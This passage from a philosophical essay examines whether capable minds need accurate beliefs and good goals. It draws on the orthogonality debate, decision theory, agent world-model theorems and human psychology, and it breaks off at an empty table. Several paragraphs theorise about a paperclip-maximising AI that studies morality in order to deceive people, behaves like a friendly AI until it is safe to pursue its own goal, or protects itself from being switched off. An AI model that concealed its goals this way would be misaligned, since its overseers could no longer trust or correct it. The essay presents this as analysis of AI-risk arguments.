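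Taylor applies the same idea to Yudkowsky's example of an alien who pays a million dollars for every paperclip. The example replaces an odd goal, wanting paperclips for their own sake, with an odd belief, that somebody will pay a fortune for them. She accepts the replacement but points out that intelligent people would keep revising their beliefs about the alien, including what it counts as a paperclip and whether it can be trusted to pay. By analogy, a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake might revise that goal.

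The example also suggests that a capable mind could hold absurd beliefs, as long as a distorted goal makes up for them. If Ruth's forecast is right, Owen's is badly wrong, yet his stall earns exactly as much as hers. But the two distortions have to match for every possible choice, which is unlikely to happen by accident, and they have to change together. If a friend corrects Owen's forecast but not his values, he will start stocking ice cream on days when something else would have sold better.

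### Skills that belong to one goal

*Orthogonality is expensive* accepts that people can design a machine for any goal, and addresses the engineering question of whether a finished machine could switch goals while running. Switching would be easy if the machine's world model, planner and scoring rule were separate parts, because only the scoring rule would have to change, much as a navigation app needs only a new destination.

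Many systems trained with rewards learn directly which action to take in each situation, without searching through possible plans, and what they learn for one reward may be useless for another. Some also represent only the parts of the world that matter for the reward, so they lack information that would help with a different goal. Engineers accept this because planning afresh at each step takes enormous amounts of computing. According to the essay, real systems, like human brains, will probably fall somewhere between fully separating intelligence from goals and not separating them at all.

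This connection between ability and goals doesn't favour good goals. A system trained to pick pockets would be as attached to picking pockets as one trained to nurse the sick would be to nursing. One commenter on the essay applied this to language models, saying that a chatbot may be easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to align with seeking power, but that training on long strategic tasks could reverse this. Another commenter thought these models can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have, because their training text contains all of them.

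Even if a mind is built with separate parts, they may not stay separate. Taylor notes that some theoretical designs make predictions by searching through huge numbers of programs. Such a search could find a program with its own aims, which could then take over the rest of the system. A designer could therefore give a machine one goal and end up with a machine that pursues another, but the argument doesn't show that the new goal would be better.

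### Aaronson's large angle

Taylor and the engineering argument leave open whether intelligent minds tend to have better goals. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, argues that they do. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mainly about heroin. But he thinks that when intelligence and goals are this unrelated, there has normally been "some effort spent prying them apart". He rejects the "practically-relevant version" of orthogonality and says that at most he believes in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", meaning that intelligence and goals are largely but not completely independent.

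If the angle is large, intelligence only weakly predicts the quality of a mind's goals. An angle of 80 degrees, for instance, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. If intelligence and the quality of goals both followed bell curves, the more intelligent of two minds picked at random would have the better goals about 56% of the time at 80 degrees, and 75% of the time at 45 degrees.

Aaronson's main argument is that education has, on the whole, improved people's goals along with their abilities. He says it helped to end slavery and emancipate women, though he accepts that the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's nuclear programme, had never learnt to build a bomb. Anyone who accepts the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, he argues, can't regard knowledge as a means of moral improvement, and must think it good in people who already share their values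 and bad in everybody else. In the usual story, the paperclip-maker masters moral philosophy in order to deceive us but never uses it to question its own goal. Aaronson replies that this is possible but not "trivial".

He also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of orthogonality. The more moral side won, he argues, partly because its morals attracted more intelligent people, while Germany drove out many of its best scientists. But this is only one war, and the winning side also had far more factories and soldiers, many of them from Stalin's Soviet Union. He describes academics who supported the Nazis as mostly second-rate, with exceptions including the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan. He dismisses Martin Heidegger as the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi, but this pattern is hard to test if a thinker's politics may affect how highly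 we rate his thought.

Even if education makes people morally better, it might not do the same for machines. Suppose a girl who has always been kind to her friends reads a slave's memoir and becomes an abolitionist. The book gave her facts and a vivid sense of another person's life, and these changed her views because she was already kind. A mind with no kindness could read the same book and learn how slaves escaped without coming to oppose slavery.

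A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that many traits that go together in human minds need not go together in artificial ones. A correlation among people may come from what they have in common. For example, houses with more floor space usually have more bedrooms, but an aircraft hangar has a large floor and no bedrooms.

Aaronson's best answer is that language models are not random minds, because they learn from what people have written. He doubts that ChatGPT has a single goal, and suggests that future AIs may have partial or changeable ones. He is "just enough of a moral realist" to think that an AI whose goals included the pursuit of wisdom would not kill us for paperclips. By 2025, after reading a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he was less definite, and wrote that he did not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that will matter in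 practice. In the comments he remained sceptical of strong versions of the orthogonality thesis, but said that the answer was not obvious.

### Intelligence and conduct in people

Aaronson supports his view with history and famous names. More intelligent people also seem modestly less likely to commit crimes, on average. People with criminal convictions tend to score somewhat lower on intelligence tests than people without them.

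Part of this difference may have nothing to do with goals. Less intelligent offenders may be easier to catch. Poverty and a violent home can lower a child's test scores and also lead him into crime. Comparing brothers removes some such influences but not all, since one brother may have had a head injury or worse friends.

Even if intelligence does reduce crime, it might do so by changing people's means rather than their final goals. For example, two cousins might both want a fast car and not much care how they get it. One becomes a tax adviser and buys the car, while the other fails his exams and steals one. The tax adviser's goals are no better, but he has an easier legal way to achieve them. If this explains much of the relation between intelligence and crime, then crime figures show that intelligent people have less need to steal. They are little evidence of what a machine would do when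 theft was the easiest way to get what it wanted.

Honesty and altruism are harder to measure. In a common kind of experiment, people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report, so the researcher can detect lying only by comparing a group's reports with the results expected by chance. An intelligent person might lie less because she values honesty, or because she suspects a trick. Gifts to charity depend on income, which tends to rise with intelligence. Generosity also often benefits the giver when people meet again.

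A comment on *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* takes this last point to its extreme. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The commenter suggests that if a mind's whole world were this game repeated, everyone would come to value cooperation. This is too strong, because constant betrayal is also a stable strategy if everybody else betrays. Also, a player who cooperates to avoid revenge shows skill at the game without showing any concern for the other player.

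Evidence about final goals would have to come from kindness that requires sacrifice, goes unobserved and is unlikely to bring anything in return. A clear correlation between intelligence and this kind of kindness would support Aaronson's view of people, but we still would not know how much of the effect came from intelligence itself and how much from the sympathy that most people already have.

### What competition removes

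Land's prediction that minds which keep their values will lose doesn't depend on human psychology. Competition changes a population when its members differ, the differences affect how well they do, and the successful ones multiply. Competition therefore removes a belief or goal only if members who hold it do worse as a result.

Suppose two trading programs start with equal funds and reinvest what they earn, but one spends a little on paperclips and ends each round with 1% less than it would have had. After 100 rounds, the program that buys paperclips has about 27% of their combined funds, and after 500 rounds it has less than 1%. Although a small handicap hardly matters in a single race, as Christiano's toy model showed, it can become decisive when the competition is repeated.

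*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) builds on Taylor's thesis and moves it closer to Land's view. The essay grants that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, but argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals centre on intelligence and keeping their options open have an advantage. A paperclip-maker has to preserve the idea of a paperclip through every revolution in its understanding of physics and resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable. Its rivals don't have to do either. The essay also points out that human drives have grown far beyond their origins. For example, an urge to explore the next valley has become an urge to map the cosmos.

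But a paperclip-maker can also pursue intelligence as a means, and put off making paperclips until it is safe to start. While it waits, it may behave exactly like an agent that values intelligence for its own sake. Taylor expects a friendly AI and a paperclip-maker to agree on priorities for a very long time, and to differ mainly over what to do with the resources in the distant future. Competition would then remove impatient paperclip-makers and leave patient ones. Taylor replies that translating the goal still takes resources, but she doesn't estimate how much, and remembering what a paperclip is seems to take little compared with running an economy.

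The essay concedes more to another objection, that a system with a stupid goal might win once and then prevent all further competition. It answers that staying in control would take constant intelligence, since the winner would have to watch for new threats and police its own descendants. This shows that the winner would need to stay capable, but not that it would need to change its goal, because no rivals would be left to punish it for keeping that goal.

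Competition doesn't always favour intelligence either. In the comments, a critic pointed out that ants are very successful, and that small programs which replicate quickly and copy useful tricks might defeat a few very intelligent ones. The reply was that ants don't compete with us for control of the world, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but thinking takes energy and time, and more of it helps only while the benefits outweigh the resources it uses.

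The essay lists findings that would count against its claim. One would be that capable models keep their literal training targets even when their understanding of the world changes greatly. Another would be that agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence when they compete in complex environments. The essay reports no contests between these two kinds of agents, so for now the claim rests on an analogy with evolution.

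Heylighen uses evolution to argue that language models have no source for the drive to survive and expand that Land considers inevitable. Animals have values, he says, because living things must constantly maintain themselves or die. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry that would otherwise kill it, so taste acts as a stand-in for natural selection. Language models have never had to keep themselves alive. They produce answers for other people and take their goals from users' requests.

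He also argues that intelligence can't work without values, because of the frame problem. There are too many possible actions and consequences for any machine to examine them all. Even 60 yes-or-no decisions allow more than a billion billion combinations. A mind needs some sense of what is worth considering, and he thinks language models get theirs from the human values in their training text. This is a good reason to expect a capable mind to have many rules of thumb about what matters. But a paperclip-maker could also learn such rules, such as paying attention to the price of steel and ignoring the colour of the factory door.

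Heylighen's contrast between animals and language models also leaves out selection by companies, which keep the versions that score well and please customers. This selection could favour agents that protect themselves, if such agents finished more tasks, or agents that readily let people switch them off, if customers preferred those.

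## How much a capable agent loses by holding false beliefs

Evolution and commercial selection can remove a false belief only if it makes its holder do worse, and often it doesn't. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a gambler believes the figure is 80%. A friend offers her a £10 bet at even money and lets her choose the side. She backs heads and gains £2 on average (0.6 × £10 − 0.4 × £10), just as she would if she knew the true figure.

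The error becomes very expensive if she makes many bets and uses her belief to decide how much to stake. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the share of her wealth to stake each time so that it grows fastest in the long run. At even money the share is 2q − 1, where q is her chance of winning. She should therefore stake 20%, but because she believes 80% she stakes 60%. If f is the share she stakes, the expected growth in the logarithm of her wealth is

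0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is about +0.020 for a stake of 20% and −0.085 for a stake of 60%. The table shows what different beliefs do to £1,000 over 100 bets if heads comes up exactly 60 times.

| Believed chance of heads | Share staked | Growth per bet | Growth lost per bet | £1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.020 | £1,000 |
| 60% (true) | 20% | +0.020 | 0 | £7,490 |
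| 70% | 40% | −0.002 | 0.023 | £783 |
| 80% | 60% | −0.085 | 0.105 | 21p |
| 100% | 100% | unlimited loss | unlimited | £0 |

The lost growth equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a believed probability q is from the true probability p:

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. It exactly equals the growth rate a Kelly bettor loses by believing q when the true probability is p. She multiplies her wealth by 2q when she wins and by 2(1 − q) when she loses, while an accurate bettor multiplies hers by 2p and 2(1 − p). Subtracting the first bettor's growth rate from the accurate bettor's cancels the 2s and leaves D.

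Small errors cause little loss on this measure, and the loss at first grows roughly with the square of the error. False certainty is the worst case, because someone who is certain that a coin will land heads bets everything and loses it all the first time it lands tails.

The £10 bet was harmless because a yes-or-no choice depends only on which side of a threshold the belief falls. If the friend instead asks her to risk £10 to win £4 on heads, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of heads is above 71%. The gambler accepts and loses £1.60 on average, while someone who believed the chance was 60% would refuse. An error does harm only if it changes what a person does. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a study of AI agents, calculates the loss in general by multiplying the chance that the agent takes each action by how far that action falls short of the best one, then adding up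 the results. The total is zero if the agent takes only the best actions its information allows.

The gambler could keep her false belief and do as well as anybody if she staked only a third of the amount she calculated from the Kelly rule. Her caution would be a second distortion that cancelled the first, as with Owen at his market stall. But a mind that makes many different decisions will meet many thresholds, and eventually one of them is likely to fall between what it believes and what is true.

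### The good regulator theorem

Mathematicians have tried to prove that anything that controls its surroundings well must have an accurate picture of them. The best-known argument is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In their set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and the response determine the outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they vary as little as possible.

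A regulator that responds to the same state in two ways, leading to two different outcomes, is not the best possible one, because it could make the outcomes less varied by always choosing the response that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall. If both responses lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random is needlessly complex. The simplest of the most successful regulators therefore gives one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model of the system and conclude that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

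A paperweight keeps papers on a desk whichever way the wind blows. Under the good regulator theorem, it counts as a model of the wind because it gives one fixed response to each state, even though that response is always the same. Most people would expect more from a model. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes this point about constant regulators. It also notes that the theorem assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly, and that a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would meet the test of low entropy. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics. Conant and Ashby conceded that some of the best regulators are not models, but only ones that are more complex than they need to be.

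Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that such theorems define "internal model" so loosely that the term covers systems that don't use one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a weaker version that avoids this problem. Whenever a system keeps itself or its surroundings within some acceptable range, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs that change with what it senses. But another observer might attribute different beliefs to it, and the beliefs may be trivial, so a system can control one thing well while knowing almost nothing.

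### What success across many situations requires

Stronger results come from asking an agent to do well in many situations. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a world of variables, each with a finite number of possible values, that affect one another. The agent observes some of them and makes one decision. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. They make three main assumptions:

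- The decision affects the agent's utility directly, but does not change any of the other variables that the utility depends on.
- The best policy depends on how likely the variables are to take their various values.
- The agent keeps its regret below a limit δ after any "local" change to the world, or any random mixture of such changes, when it knows what has changed. A local change sets a variable to a fixed value, or alters it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding two.

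Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all such worlds, anyone who knew what the agent would do after each change could work out an approximate causal model of every variable that influences its utility. The model is exact if the agent is perfect, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ. An imperfect agent may miss weak causal links. The exceptions are finely tuned worlds, such as one where a variable affects how much the utility fluctuates but never its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model makes it possible to find a policy with low regret.

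One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on the patients to find out what works now. To keep making good decisions there, and on every other ward that differs in its own way, she must know roughly how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) dropped the restriction to a single decision and studied an agent that pursues many goals in a world whose rules don't change. The world has finitely many states, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two possible actions, and does not choose at random. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed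 at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would.

The theorem concerns P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07. For goals of up to 1,001 steps, it is at most about 0.02. If the agent does only half as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is still at most 0.1.

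The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lift door opens 70% of the time when a robot presses the button. The robot has a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, and it must choose one at the start. The first succeeds if the door opens at most k times in 100 presses, and the second succeeds if it opens more than k times. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It should switch at around 70, and the value of k at which it switches shows how often it expects the door to open. A robot that relied on a figure of 90% would choose wrongly whenever k was between about 70 and 90, just as the gambler accepted a bad bet whose threshold lay between 60% and 80%.

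Real agents are very good at some goals and very bad at others, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumption. In a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, these agents failed completely at some goals of every length. The estimates were still accurate on average as long as the agents did well on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could manage longer goals.

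Later papers relaxed other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that partly choose at random and cannot see the whole state of the world. With random choices, the theorem requires δ below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) showed that good average performance on suitable tests is enough. Nayebi found that an agent that sees only part of the world also needs a memory that distinguishes between histories that call for different predictions.

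These results are good evidence for the belief part of the dependence claim. An agent that succeeds at long and varied goals can't be badly wrong about how its actions affect the world, whatever its training. The results also suggest that such agents are hard to make, because training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, as Richens and colleagues point out. Pinker made a related point in the conversation Walker hosted: knowledge has to come from exploring the world, for instance through clinical trials, so it can't arrive instantaneously.

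### Beliefs that the theorems leave free

Under the theorems, an agent can still be wrong about some things. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its very next action even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. An imperfect agent can also be wrong about rare events, because the permitted error may be large relative to their probability. For example, a lift that gets stuck once in 10,000 presses might never matter to the robot's goals.

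An agent with one goal needs to know little about its world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) found that the best policy for a single reward contains n log m bits of information about the world, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions in each state. In a world with 20 states and 4 actions, that is 40 bits, while fully describing the world would take 1,600 probabilities. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that language model agents able to achieve intentions common to many tasks must have a partial model of the world.

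An agent can achieve every goal in its world and still hold some false causal beliefs. A gardener who can control neither dew nor air temperature may believe that dew makes the night air cold, when in fact the cold causes the dew. She still covers her seedlings on the right nights. Her mistake matters only when something new stops dew and cold from occurring together, for example when she buys a heater for her greenhouse and expects the dew to keep it cold anyway. This is why Richens and colleagues say that adapting to new worlds takes more knowledge than achieving new goals in an old one.

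Nayebi adds that even an agent that performs perfectly can be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. A doctor could choose the best treatment every time and still be wrong about whether the patient who recovered on Monday would have recovered without it. In general, he says, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that don't affect how well it achieves its goals.

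The theorems also concern what an agent's choices encode, not what it says. A pilot who says the Earth is flat but follows the flight computer's curved routes is relying on the Earth being round. If a belief is what a mind relies on, he barely believes the Earth is flat.

An agent can have accurate beliefs and still fail, so failure after a surprise is weaker evidence of false belief than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) examined small language models trained on taxi journeys through Manhattan. They were very good at finding short routes, but the street map implied by their answers was incoherent, and they got worse at reaching the destination when the researchers forced detours on them. The models seemed to have false beliefs that did no harm until circumstances changed. But *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) looked inside one of these models,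 which had learnt from random walks through the city, and found a highly faithful map that the model used to navigate. In that model, at least, the failures came from how it used the map to find its way.

### Cases where accuracy seems not to pay

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours perceptions that track what is useful to an animal, not what is true. In simulations that he published with Justin Mark and Brian Marion in 2010, artificial creatures competed for territories containing resources. Some saw the exact amounts but used more energy to do so, and they often died out when competing with others that saw only a crude signal.

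This can happen even if we ignore energy use. Suppose pools of water contain 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of salt, in equal numbers, and an animal thrives on 2 or 3 units but sickens on 1 or 4. The animal can see only two colours. If it sees 1 and 2 as red and 3 and 4 as green, green pools are always saltier than red ones, but half the pools of each colour will make it ill. If it sees 2 and 3 as green and 1 and 4 as red, it can stay healthy by drinking only from green pools, though it can no longer tell from their colour which pools are saltier.

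This arrangement works because the animal has only one use for salt. If it later needs very salty water to kill a parasite, the useful colours won't distinguish the saltiest pools from the freshest. Marlene Berke and colleagues made this objection in 2022 and supported it with simulations. As they gave creatures more independent goals, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared. This result agrees with the theorems about general agents. Also, the animal with useful colours doesn't believe anything false. Green reliably indicates that the salt is in the safe range, and the animal only lacks information that the other animal has.

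Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett asked in 2009 whether evolution ever favours false beliefs. Many apparent examples are cautious behaviour that doesn't require a false belief. A walker who hears a rustle in the grass and thinks there is a 5% chance of a snake will step aside, because stepping aside takes a moment and a bite could kill her. McKay and Dennett rejected most candidates for reasons like this, and accepted only positive illusions, which are flattering beliefs about one's own qualities, control and prospects.

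A novelist might believe that her first book has an even chance of finding a publisher when the real chance is one in twenty. If the book is worth finishing at the real odds, but she would lose heart if she knew them, the illusion helps her. The main objection to claims that such illusions help is that most of the evidence is correlational. Healthy and successful people have good reasons to be optimistic, so their optimism may be a result of their success. The novelist's illusion also helps only because her effort depends on her hopes. An agent that could work just as hard knowing the real odds would lose nothing by knowing them, and it would be less likely to make bad decisions based on false hopes, such as borrowing money against future royalties.

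Gerd Gigerenzer's argument concerns simple rules such as "take the best." To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using this rule first checks the most reliable clue, such as whether each city has a top football team. If only one does, she picks that city and ignores the other clues. Otherwise she checks the next clue. In 1999 Gigerenzer, Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 prediction problems. Regression was more accurate on the data used to fit the two methods (77% to 75%), but take the best was more accurate on new data (71% to 68%), even though it used fewer than a third as many clues.

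The simple rule does well because complicated methods can fit accidents in a small sample as if they were real patterns. But Paula Parpart and colleagues showed in 2018 that people can do still better by using all the clues and giving less weight to the doubtful ones. Using the rule well also requires true beliefs about which clue is most reliable, and some sense of when to use it. Somebody who put the clues in the wrong order, or used the football rule in a country that plays cricket, would do badly.

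Gigerenzer therefore shows that a mind can safely ignore a lot of information, but not that false beliefs are harmless. People also succeed with methods whose workings they misunderstand, but these methods too depend on accurate beliefs about which steps produce the result.

### Intelligence and rational thinking in people

Humans offer a more direct test, because psychologists can measure intelligence and rational thinking separately. Keith Stanovich argues that intelligence tests miss much of what makes people rational. The tests measure how well people reason when a problem plainly calls for it, but not whether they notice that a problem needs thought or are willing to question their beliefs. In 1993 he coined "dysrationalia" for irrational thinking in people of adequate intelligence.

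In a study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, American students read about a make of car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles. About three-quarters thought the United States should be allowed to ban the car when it was German, but only about half thought Germany should be allowed to ban it when it was American. Students with high scores on a college entrance test showed this bias about as much as the others. Other studies of "myside" bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's own side, have also found almost no correlation with intelligence.

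But other kinds of rational thinking correlate fairly closely with intelligence. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of rational thinking in 2016, and total scores on it had a correlation of about 0.7 with cognitive ability. If both followed bell curves, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also be the more rational about three times in four. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since the test includes questions on probability and scientific reasoning that resemble those in intelligence tests. Intelligent people with poor judgement are therefore common, even though the two traits are related.

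In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff studied whether poor judgement harms people. They tested 360 adults from around Pittsburgh on whether they judged their own knowledge accurately, followed decision rules correctly, gave up on failing investments, and avoided being swayed by wording. They also asked about bad outcomes that better decisions might have prevented, from missing a flight to spending a night in jail. People who scored higher on the tests reported fewer bad outcomes, with a correlation of about 0.3, and the relation remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

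With a correlation of 0.3, the person with the better score would have the better record in only about 60% of random pairs. People also reported their own histories, and those who had always been short of money may have been more likely to go bankrupt through no fault of their own. Only some of the tests measured the accuracy of beliefs, so the result is better evidence that rational thinking in general is useful than that true beliefs are.

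Forecasting tests beliefs directly. Starting in 2011, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran a large project in which volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and wars. The project scored them by the squared gap between each forecast and what happened, so lower scores were better. In the simplest version, giving 80% to an event that occurs scores 0.04. In an analysis of 743 forecasters published in 2015, accuracy had a correlation of about 0.2 with intelligence, 0.2 with political knowledge, and 0.1 with willingness to consider opposing views. The strongest correlation, about 0.5, was with how often people updated their forecasts. Frequent updating partly reflects effort, since people who come back to a question also learn the latest news. Still, the result gives Deutsch some support, because it suggests that a habit of revising beliefs can matter more for accuracy than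 raw intelligence does.

People can be effective without being accurate, however. Tetlock's 2005 study examined thousands of political predictions that 284 experts had made over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Most still had good careers, and those the media consulted most tended to be less accurate than the others. Nobody had been checking their predictions against events, and audiences find a confident story more appealing than a probability of 60%.

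### Experts who are credulous outside their field

Kary Mullis won a Nobel Prize for inventing the polymerase chain reaction, the method that laboratories use to copy DNA. He also defended astrology and denied that HIV causes AIDS. These beliefs did not spoil his chemistry, because none of his experiments depended on astrology, and his mistakes about chemistry showed up in the results. If he mixed the wrong ingredients, for example, the DNA didn't copy.

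Anecdotes like this show that someone can excel in a difficult field and still hold absurd beliefs elsewhere. We can't use them to estimate how common such people are, because a Nobel laureate who believes in astrology is more memorable than one who doesn't. Mullis is a human counterexample to Loosemore's view that such a flaw would spread to the rest of a mind's thinking, if ignoring the evidence on AIDS counts as the same kind of flaw.

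Nobody can be sure beforehand which beliefs will matter, as in Deutsch's example of uranium, so even a belief that seems safely separate can become important. Steve Jobs had long trusted in unusual diets, which did no obvious harm to Apple. When doctors found a tumour in his pancreas in 2003, he put off surgery for nine months and tried diets and other alternative treatments first. Specialists disagree about whether the delay shortened his life, since his cancer grew slowly, but his trust in diets was now affecting how he treated a life-threatening illness.

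A false belief can also harm other people while doing its holder little harm. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and his government was slow to provide the drugs that treat it. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. Mbeki's party still won a general election during that period with almost 70% of the vote.

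## What differences in ability between human cultures show

Differences in judgement between individuals look small beside the difference between what people could do 30,000 years ago and what they can do now. Nobody then could smelt iron, predict an eclipse or cure an infected wound with penicillin. Supporters of the dependence claim can argue from this contrast:

1. Human brains have changed little over many thousands of years.
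2. What people can do has changed enormously over the same period.
3. So most of the change must come from the content of people's minds, meaning their knowledge, methods, values and habits of thought.

If this is right, a mind's ideas can matter far more than its hardware, and a machine with a powerful processor but bad ideas might achieve very little.

The premise about brains is fairly secure for the last 30,000 years or so, but less secure for earlier times. People who lived in Morocco about 300,000 years ago had brains roughly as large as ours but longer and flatter. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared fossil skulls in 2018 and found that the rounder modern shape developed gradually, reaching its present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether the change in shape affected how people thought.

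The conclusion also needs care because it is about many people's minds, not one person's. A surgeon relies on strangers' knowledge of how to make steel, anaesthetics and electricity, none of which she could make herself. Much of the change in ability may come from how many people share their knowledge, rather than from differences between individual minds.

### Deutsch's static societies

Deutsch argues that our ancestors' larger brains helped them preserve their culture rather than improve it. They could already create knowledge before our subspecies appeared, since they made clothes and campfires using skills that were not in their genes. If evolution had enlarged their brains because innovation was useful, he reasons, each invention would have opened the way to others and progress would have been rapid. Instead, almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years, and in a typical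 generation nobody benefited from any progress.

Deutsch then asks how creative people could have failed to innovate for so long, even by accident. He answers that cultures compete to survive, much as genes do, and that the ones people copy most faithfully last longest. Faithful copying requires people to suppress new ideas. So adults in these cultures, which he calls static, must have trained children until the children dreaded anything new and were psychologically unable to depart from tradition.

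On this view, progress begins when people learn to tolerate criticism. Deutsch's early example is Athens. According to Times Higher Education's review of his 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, he contrasts open societies such as Athens with closed ones such as Sparta, and rejects explanations of Western dominance by geography and climate. Strange Loop Canon's *Gradualist Progress and The Beginning of Infinity* describes places like Athens in his account of history as oases that soon dried up. Lasting change came with the Enlightenment, which Deutsch credited, in the conversation that Walker hosted, with "traditions of criticism", or customs of questioning what is established.

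Early technology did change slowly. Toolmakers made teardrop-shaped hand axes for more than a million years, with modest changes. But people also made beads, engraved patterns on lumps of ochre, sewed with needles and painted caves long before anybody farmed, so change continued in later prehistory, though slowly. Archaeologists could not check Deutsch's claim that there were no new worldviews or interests, because songs, stories and most wooden objects leave no trace.

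Deutsch's explanation for the slow pace is conjecture, because we can't learn from excavations how Stone Age parents treated inventive children. Anthropologists who have lived with modern foragers mostly describe indulgent parents, and children who spend much of the day playing without adults. Ancient foragers may have been different, but this evidence hardly suggests the relentless oppression he infers. There are also milder explanations. People lived in small, scattered groups, so a good idea could easily die with its inventor, and the climate of the last ice age may have changed too quickly for farming.

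Deutsch grants that population affects progress, but thinks it has never been the biggest factor, because Athens was small and achieved more than far larger populations. It is hard to learn much from one city that we remember because it succeeded. Athens also had silver mines, a seaborne trade and many thousands of slaves. It put Socrates to death, partly for what he taught. In 404 BC it lost a long war to Sparta, which had help from Persia. A society that discouraged change, as Sparta did, could evidently be very effective at something it cared about.

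Historians agree that knowledge and wealth grew at an unprecedented rate after the Enlightenment, but they disagree about why. Like Deutsch, the economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks a culture of open scientific argument played an important role. Others emphasise cheap coal, high wages or colonies.

### The rise in test scores

Psychologists have measured one large change in ability over a period too short for much genetic change. In the 1980s James Flynn documented that average intelligence test scores had been rising in many countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites two large meta-analyses that estimated the rise at about three IQ points a decade over the twentieth century. The rise has since slowed or stopped in some countries and reversed in others.

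Average scores could in principle rise or fall over time because higher-scoring or lower-scoring families have more children. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this in 2018 with the scores of Norwegian conscripts. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell, and both trends also appeared when they compared brothers. Since brothers have the same parents, something in the environment must have changed.

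Three points a decade adds up to 30 points in a century, so the average person of a hundred years ago would score about 70 by today's standards, near the level at which doctors consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Yet those people ran railways and raised families. Flynn concluded that people had not become more intelligent in every sense but had learnt to think in ways that score well on the tests. He suggested that an American in 1900, if asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that gets full marks is that both are mammals.

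The pattern of gains supports him. According to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, gains have been about twice as large in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as in crystallized intelligence, which depends on acquired knowledge. *To g or Not to g?* examined 1,187 children who took three versions of the same test between 1957 and 1999. If a single general ability had improved, scores should have risen most on the subtests that best measure it, but the gains did not closely follow this pattern. So the Flynn effect is strong evidence that culture can change how well people do certain kinds of thinking, but much weaker evidence that it has made them more effective in general.

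Schooling is one likely cause of the rise. People with more education score higher, but this could simply be because people who score higher stay in education. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, therefore combined 142 estimates from studies designed to separate the two explanations, with over 600,000 participants in all. The studies used three methods:

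| Method | Comparison | Gain from one more year |
|---|---|---|
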